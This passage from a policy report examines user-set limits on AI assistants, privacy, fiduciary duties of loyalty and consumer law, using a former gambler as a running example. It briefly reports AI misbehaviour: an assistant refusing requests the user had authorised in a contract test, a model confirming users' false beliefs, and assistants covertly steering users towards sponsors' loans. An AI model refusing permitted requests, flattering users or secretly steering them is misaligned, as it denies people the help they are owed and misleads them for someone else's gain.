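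They may also misread the silence. Suppose the user starts out thinking it 50% likely that the system works. With no ban, the assistant would point out a problem within three months 80% of the time if the system didn't work, and 20% of the time if it did. Three months without criticism would then be good evidence, and should raise the user's confidence to:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

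The ban prevents criticism whether or not the system works, so hearing none should leave the user's confidence at 50%. A user who has forgotten the ban could reach 80% without any evidence.

Asking an assistant to keep quiet is different from asking it to agree. Zhou and colleagues argue that training shouldn't reinforce a false answer because it is reassuring. If the user asks whether five losing bets in a row make the next one more likely to win, the assistant should say no, whatever limits the user has set. If the user asks what it thinks of their betting system, it can reply, "You asked me not to criticise this, so I've left out my assessment. Would you like it?" It has to give the same reply when its assessment is favourable, or the user could infer from the reply that the assessment is negative.

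Users' right to choose their sources therefore covers what the assistant volunteers, but shouldn't stop it from answering a direct question. A ban on criticism should also expire after a few months unless the user renews it, and should make an exception for serious danger to health or finances. The ban on betting talk already meets the most important condition, because the user can ask about betting at any time and get an honest answer.

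### When more control makes people less careful

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, tested whether people who feel in control of their information reveal more of it. They compare this possibility with the claim that drivers who wear seat belts drive more recklessly.

In the first of their three experiments, 132 students answered questions for a new campus networking site. Half learned that the site would publish their profiles. The others learned that it would publish a random half of the profiles, which gave them less control but also less exposure. The first group answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions, and the second answered 61.5%. The second group was more cautious even though its members could expect the site to publish their answers to only about 31% of those questions.

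The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who would see the profiles. Students answered fewer questions if faculty members could see the site as well, but faculty access made less difference when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues think that feeling in control of publication distracted students from considering who would read their profiles.

Only the third experiment gave people more control than usual. The researchers asked 134 students ten questions about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs. One group read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. They could keep an answer private by skipping the question, but nobody pointed this out. Another group had a box to tick if they agreed to publication, and a third had a separate box for each question. Both designs increased the share of answers that people gave and allowed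 the researchers to publish. Compared with the first group, the increase was about 25 percentage points with the single box and about 36 with the separate boxes. A fourth group had additional boxes for gender, age and country of birth, and everyone in it agreed to the publication of all three, although this made them much easier to identify.

The experiments have weaknesses. Random publication takes away control, but it also makes people uncertain and makes answering less worthwhile for anyone who wants to be seen on the site. Brandimarte and colleagues checked for a general loss of effort and found none. They explain the third result by saying that control eases people's privacy worries, but allowing for those worries reduced the effects only from 25 to 22 points for the single box and from 36 to 30 for the separate ones. Most of the effect must have come from something else, or from worries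 that the researchers' questions didn't capture. The researchers also acknowledge that there is no objective standard for how much the students should have revealed.

There doesn't seem to be a published direct replication with human participants. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tests for the effect in simulated users, but that can only show whether the simulation matches the original result. Masur and Ranzini repeated three other well-known studies of what people share online. About two thirds of the effects were significant and in the original direction, but the link between greater concern about privacy and less disclosure reversed. That is another reason to doubt the part of the explanation that depends on worry.

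In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some users of assistants with memory doubted that deleting a memory had any real effect.

The experiments are still a good reason for caution, because users can easily mistake limits on an assistant for general protection. After setting up a day's wait, a ban on betting talk and a filter for bookmakers' emails, the former gambler may feel safe enough to tell the assistant about a debt they have hidden from their husband. None of those limits affects who can read the chat. Even a limit that protects the chats, and halves the chance that any one disclosure will do harm, would leave the user worse off if it led them to disclose more than twice as much.

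A provider could state next to each switch what the switch doesn't do, for example, "This delays payments. It does not hide your chats from us." Users can also write themselves this kind of reminder. They can compare the notes the assistant saved in the month before they set a limit with those from the month after. A sudden increase in sensitive notes would suggest that the limit has made them less careful.

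### Whether imposed limits are worse

Someone might accept all of this and still think that limits set by providers or states are the greater danger. A user can lift their own limit, even one someone else has exploited. A provider that refuses to discuss betting with anyone, or a state that bans all payments to bookmakers, openly overrides people who have thought about the matter and disagree. In the invented example, a universal ban would restrict 9,800 people without a gambling problem to protect 200.

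This is a serious objection to imposed limits, but their openness is an advantage. People who know about a restriction can complain, switch provider or vote against it, while the user who clicked on Safe Money doesn't know there is anything to object to. A limit that applies to everyone also doesn't reveal who has a gambling problem, because the chance that someone subject to it has one is still 2%. So an imposed limit usually takes away more choice, while a self-chosen one is easier to exploit secretly. Which is worse depends on how much the limit restricts and how well its owner can inspect it.

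Gamstop combines the two approaches by requiring licensed firms to take part while letting each person decide whether to join. For limits on an assistant, this seems better than a universal ban or relying entirely on the provider's goodwill, though Harriet's experience shows how much depends on firms outside the scheme.

### Telling a protective limit from an exploited one

| Question | Signs that the limit protects the user | Signs that someone is exploiting it |
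|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | The user proposed it, or confirmed it alone at a calm moment | It came from a preset, a loaded question or a person the user is afraid to refuse |
| Who gains from it? | Mainly the user | A lender, a partner or the provider gains in a way the user doesn't know about |
| Who can see it? | Only the software that applies it | Sales and advertising systems, or people the user didn't choose |
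| How does it end? | The user can lift it by a procedure they accepted in advance | Someone who benefits from it has to agree |
| What does it hide? | Unwanted remarks, which the user can still ask for | The facts the user would need in order to reconsider it |
| What does the user think it does? | Roughly what tests show it does | Much more than it does |

No single answer settles whether a limit is being used against the user. A provider gains from nearly every limit that keeps its users satisfied, and a frightened husband can suggest a useful one. The questions about who can see a limit and how it ends probably deserve the most weight, because other people, whatever their motives, have little to exploit if the limit stays out of sales systems and the user can lift it alone.

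The day's wait does well on all six questions, as long as the payment software doesn't share the list of held payments with anyone who sells things. Safe Money fails on most of them, but the user can keep the useful part by typing the ban on betting talk into the settings page themselves. They can then switch the package off and see which lenders reappear.

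## What providers and the law have to guarantee

The former gambler can read the saved notes, test the assistant's replies and put a wait on payments, but can't see what the developers rewarded in training or what happens to the note about gambling once it reaches the provider's other systems. People can't easily judge the work of doctors and lawyers either, so the law makes those professionals fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own.

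### A duty of loyalty

The legal scholar Jack Balkin wants to extend this idea to online companies. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), he argues that these companies encourage people to trust them but keep their operations secret, and that users can't monitor what happens to their information. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he lists three duties the companies should owe users: confidentiality, care and loyalty. These would "run with the data", so any firm that received the note about gambling from the provider would owe the user the same duties.

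In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to personal assistants. They call an assistant loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, reveals any that remain and puts the user first. They doubt that disclosure alone would achieve much, because companies would either bury the declarations in terms that nobody reads or show so many that people would dismiss them, as they do with data protection notices. They would prefer to tie revenue to people's use of the assistant, for example through a subscription, rather than to what it does for them, for example through a commission on loans.

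This is a good rule, though a provider that earns money from use still gains when users become dependent. Aguirre and colleagues also worry that loyal assistants might be available mainly to people who can pay. ChatGPT's paid, ad-free plans already raise that problem.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that loyalty requires more than helpfulness. An assistant that finds a loan in seconds is helpful, but it is disloyal if it put that lender first for a commission. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a company could also breach the duty of loyalty by giving its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's, such as an instruction to mention betting offers on the day of a cup final.

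Human agents already owe this duty, but an AI assistant can't, because the law treats software as a tool and software has no money to pay damages. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, would therefore place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They think courts are unlikely to do this on their own, because agency law requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions. Legislators or regulators would have to act instead. The duty they propose has four parts.

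| Obligation | In the example |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent | The provider tells the user that the lender in Safe Money pays it |
| Don't steer users towards the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially harm their interests | The assistant shows cheaper lenders too |
| Use data from the agent's work only to carry out instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses | The note about gambling keeps betting out of conversations and plays no part in choosing ads |
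| Get consent before certain high-stakes actions | The assistant asks before it borrows money |

Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated fields such as finance and health, and apply the duty only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated. The duty would then cover the assistant when it pays the bills, but might not cover a midnight conversation about a £10 bet, in which the user reveals much more. Balkin's duties would cover that conversation because they arise from holding the user's data.

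### Obedience or best interests

It isn't obvious what a loyal provider should do if the user asks in July to bet now and then. Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, describe two traditions of loyalty. Lawyers advise their clients but follow their instructions, even mistaken ones. A trustee who looks after a teenage orphan's money can pay for housing even if the teenager wants a sports car. Richards and Hartzog prefer the trustee's standard of best interests for digital consumers, who usually have much less knowledge and power than the companies.

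A provider could abuse that standard by refusing to release the user's money "in their best interests" and calling its paternalism loyalty. But Richards and Hartzog mainly propose banning companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with users' interests. This would restrain companies without giving them authority over the user's bets. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, similarly thinks a fiduciary assistant could still help someone find gambling sites. It would warn them of the risks, and suggest a helpline if they showed clear signs of a problem.

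The two standards can therefore apply to different parties. The provider should design and train the assistant with users' interests in mind, and the assistant should carry out the user's lawful instructions, including the wait the user set in March.

Loyalty to the user can also harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a man who has promised to have dinner with both his wife and a visiting secretary-general, so his assistant delays the visitor's plane. A loyal budgeting assistant might likewise help the former gambler hide a debt from their husband. Aguirre and colleagues would have an assistant consider other people because its user does, within some fixed ethical limits. If the user doesn't care about anyone else, only those limits would restrain the assistant.

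### Users and shareholders

Khan and Pozen, the best-known critics of Balkin's proposal, doubt that a company can be loyal to its users at all. They argue in *Symposium* that what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders, to whom its directors already owe duties. They don't see how to settle that conflict in the users' favour without dismantling the advertising business, which Balkin has ruled out. They also fear that a weak duty would displace stronger reforms aimed at the business model and at Facebook's dominance.

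Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that this misreads corporate law. Corporate law requires directors to make their company obey the law, which would include any legal duties to users. The asset manager BlackRock owes fiduciary duties to its customers although it also has shareholders. Tuch adds that the temptation to profit at someone else's expense is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. He accepts that strict duties could cut off some of a company's income, but thinks this might be desirable.

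Tuch seems right about the law, but Khan and Pozen's point about incentives still holds, because a company can owe a duty and still profit from breaking it. Suppose steering a user into a bad loan earns the provider £50, and one case in a hundred is discovered. The penalty for each discovered case has to exceed £5,000 (50 ÷ 0.01) before loyalty is more profitable. If the user borrowed £100, repaid £124 and can recover only the £24, the provider's expected cost of steering is 24 pence. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject relying only on private lawsuits because users can't see the steering and each usually loses little.

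Another of Khan and Pozen's arguments applies less well to assistants. They point out that Facebook gives no expert advice and doesn't need to track people to connect them with friends. An assistant does give individual advice, and it needs the note about gambling to avoid the subject. The comparison with a doctor or lawyer therefore fits an assistant better than it fits the social networks Balkin had in mind.

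### Loyalty by contract

A provider could promise to be loyal to its users. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no such promise. All four left users with most of the risk of relying on the answers, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change that. Even Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project, disclaims any fiduciary relationship with users of its own website.

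Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm could lose attorney-client privilege. This suggests that AI providers could accept limited duties if customers insisted on them.

Greenwood proposes contracts with duties specific enough to test, such as disclosing any seller's payment that influenced a recommendation. He gave such a contract to GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and had another model judge its replies. GPT-4o mini passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios, and in some of those it failed, it refused requests that the user had authorised. Only two scenarios tested whether it would resist conflicts of interest, and it passed both. The experiment shows that people can write testable duties, but it provides very little evidence about whether current assistants would keep them.

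### What European and British law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the first ban, distortion means impairing people's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

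| What the assistant does | Does it distort behaviour? | Is the harm significant? | Likely result under Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a guilt trip to stop a £40 bet | Possibly | No | Lawful |
| Invents a deadline to sell a £100 loan that costs £24 | Yes, if the user would not otherwise have borrowed | Doubtful for one loan, more likely for a series | Uncertain |
| Uses the note about gambling to time betting offers for Saturdays, and the user loses the rent | Yes, if the offers caused the bets | Probably | Probably unlawful, if the user's vulnerability is on the list or the technique is manipulative |

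Addiction isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, though a severe gambling disorder might count as a disability. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a temporary situation such as over-indebtedness can count as an economic vulnerability, but it is more doubtful about loneliness, which anyone can experience. A former gambler who is deep in debt may therefore have a stronger case than one who has paid off their debts, even if the same offer tempts both. The guidelines also allow ordinary persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy.

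It can be easier to prove distortion for a group than for one person. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people take out a loan after talking to an ordinary assistant, and 80 of 1,000 do after talking to one that secretly promotes the loan. If the promotion discouraged nobody from borrowing, it caused 30 of the 80 loans, but nobody can tell which 30. Each borrower has a 37.5% chance (30 ÷ 80) of being one of them, which is too low to win a case that requires proof that the promotion more likely than not caused the loan. A regulator could still use the comparison to show an effect on the group, and Article 5 covers groups as well as individuals. Experiments with hidden goals are designed to produce this kind of evidence.

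The former gambler pays in pounds and presumably lives in Britain, where they are protected by consumer law but not by the AI Act. British consumer law bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The EU has similar rules in its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Consumer law is often more useful than Article 5 of the AI Act because it doesn't require significant harm. It is generally enough that an unfair practice was likely to lead people to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have.

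The EU may soon replace that directive. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the directive's rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations. According to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*, the proposal would ban "dark patterns" (designs that push people into purchases) and make digital contracts easier to cancel. The proposal also covers addictive design.

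The loaded buttons on Safe Money look like a dark pattern. The EU Digital Fairness Act is meant to address such designs, but the European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the Act would protect people who use AI agents or face personalised prices.

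### What data rights add

Britain kept nearly the same data protection law as the EU, so the former gambler has these rights in either place:

- **Access.** Besides a copy of their data, they can ask what the provider uses them for and who has received them. The copy includes inferences, so "User has poor impulse control" should be in it. The provider normally has a month to answer.
- **Correction.** They can have false data corrected, though a provider may argue that an inference is an opinion and not a fact.
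- **Objection.** If they object to direct marketing, the provider has to stop using their data for it. It can't refuse by citing its own interests.
- **Portability.** They can move the data they supplied, and data recorded from their use of the service, to a competitor. Conclusions that the provider drew aren't covered.

If the provider answers truthfully and in full, these rights let the user find out whether the note about gambling reached the advertising system, but not what the developers rewarded in training. The right to portability also doesn't require the new provider to treat "Never bring up betting" as an instruction.

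### American law

In the United States, the main protection is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Hidden steering by an assistant fits the unfairness test fairly well, because users can't see it to avoid it, and a small loss to many people can count as substantial.

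It is uncertain whether the FTC will use the test this way. Genasci Smith and colleagues found that the agency's early AI cases concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer", rather than conflicts of interest. They see the FTC's actions against dark patterns as a possible precedent. Individuals can't sue under Section 5.

State laws on chatbots mostly address narrower dangers. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to make clear that the chatbot is artificial if people might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has similar rules on disclosure and suicide. Utah's law on mental health chatbots comes closest to the former gambler's concern, because it restricts companies from using what people type to choose or tailor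 ads. But it probably doesn't cover a budgeting assistant, even if the user tells it about their gambling.

Broader laws have made less progress. Colorado passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024, but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. US Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026 that would require providers of agents to register with the FTC and would forbid agents from benefiting themselves to the user's detriment.

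The draft also calls for technical standards that would let a bank verify who runs an agent and what its user has authorised. At present an agent typically logs in with the user's details, so the bank can't tell the agent from the user. With such standards, the bank could itself refuse a payment that broke the one-day wait.

### Which promises an outsider can check

OpenAI published its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), before the first ads appeared. When the test began, it added a promise about what advertisers receive. Some of these promises are much easier to check than others.

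| OpenAI's promise | What an outsider can check | What only internal records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ads have labels and stay separate from answers | The labels and layout | Very little |
| There is always a way to avoid ads | Whether the ad-free plans and settings exist | Very little |
| Ads don't influence answers | Whether replies differ between accounts with and without ads | Whether ad revenue affects training |
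| Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks | What a buyer of ads receives | Whether anyone gets more through another route |
| Users can turn off personalisation and clear their ad data | Whether the controls exist and the ads change | Whether the data are gone |
| OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent | Almost nothing | What training and product tests reward |
| Trust comes before revenue | Nothing definite | How managers decided when the two conflicted |

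The promises that matter most for autonomy are among the least verified. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* similarly describes OpenAI's privacy claims as "stated principles rather than audited facts".

The details can also change quickly. In January OpenAI planned to match ads to the current conversation. By February it was also using past chats and interactions with ads. It said then that the most relevant ad would appear first, but its auction now also takes advertisers' bids into account. OpenAI had described both arrangements as part of a test, so it didn't break its principles, but a user who read only the January post would misunderstand how the ads work.

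Providers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or steer them to pursue an agenda of the models' own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, has similar rules and more detail about dependence. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which is very close to this report's definition of autonomy. It also bars companies that build products on Claude from using it to manipulate users against their own interests.

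Outsiders can compare a model's replies with these rules, but the rules describe the provider's aims, and training may fall short of them. For example, Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude confirmed users' false beliefs. Outsiders also learn little from the rules about the provider's commercial choices, since a model can follow every rule while the company uses its conversations to sell ads.

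Published promises are still useful because, in the United States, a company that breaks one may be liable for deception, which is usually easier to prove than unfairness. A specific promise, such as giving advertisers only aggregate figures, is much easier for a regulator to enforce than a vague one, such as putting trust before revenue.

### Guarantees and the evidence for them

Balkin would let regulators inspect companies' algorithms, and most of the guarantees below depend on similar inspections. An auditor could inspect the algorithms without publishing trade secrets, as long as the company can't control the findings.

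1. **Nobody secretly pays to influence the advice.** The provider publishes its commercial ties, and independent testers compare the assistant's recommendations with and without each sponsor.
2. **Training doesn't reward the assistant for ad revenue, time spent or making users easier to please.** Auditors inspect the rewards used in training and the measures by which managers decide whether to release a new version.
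3. **Sensitive notes serve only the purposes the user chose.** The user can see a log of every system that has read the note about gambling, and auditors check that the log is complete. Encryption would be stronger evidence where it is practical, which is why Christakis wants it to back up Sealed Mode.
4. **The user's limits hold, and nobody else can change them.** The provider publishes failure rates for long chats and repeats the tests after each update. The bank's records show that payments waited as long as they should have.
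5. **The user can leave with their notes and limits.** In a trial transfer to a competitor, "Never bring up betting" arrives as an instruction, and the old provider confirms that it has deleted its copy.
6. **Serious failures reach a regulator, and users get their money back.** Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to report unauthorised actions, financial damage and major departures from instructions to the FTC. Auditors can compare those reports with users' complaints and with the refunds that the company paid.
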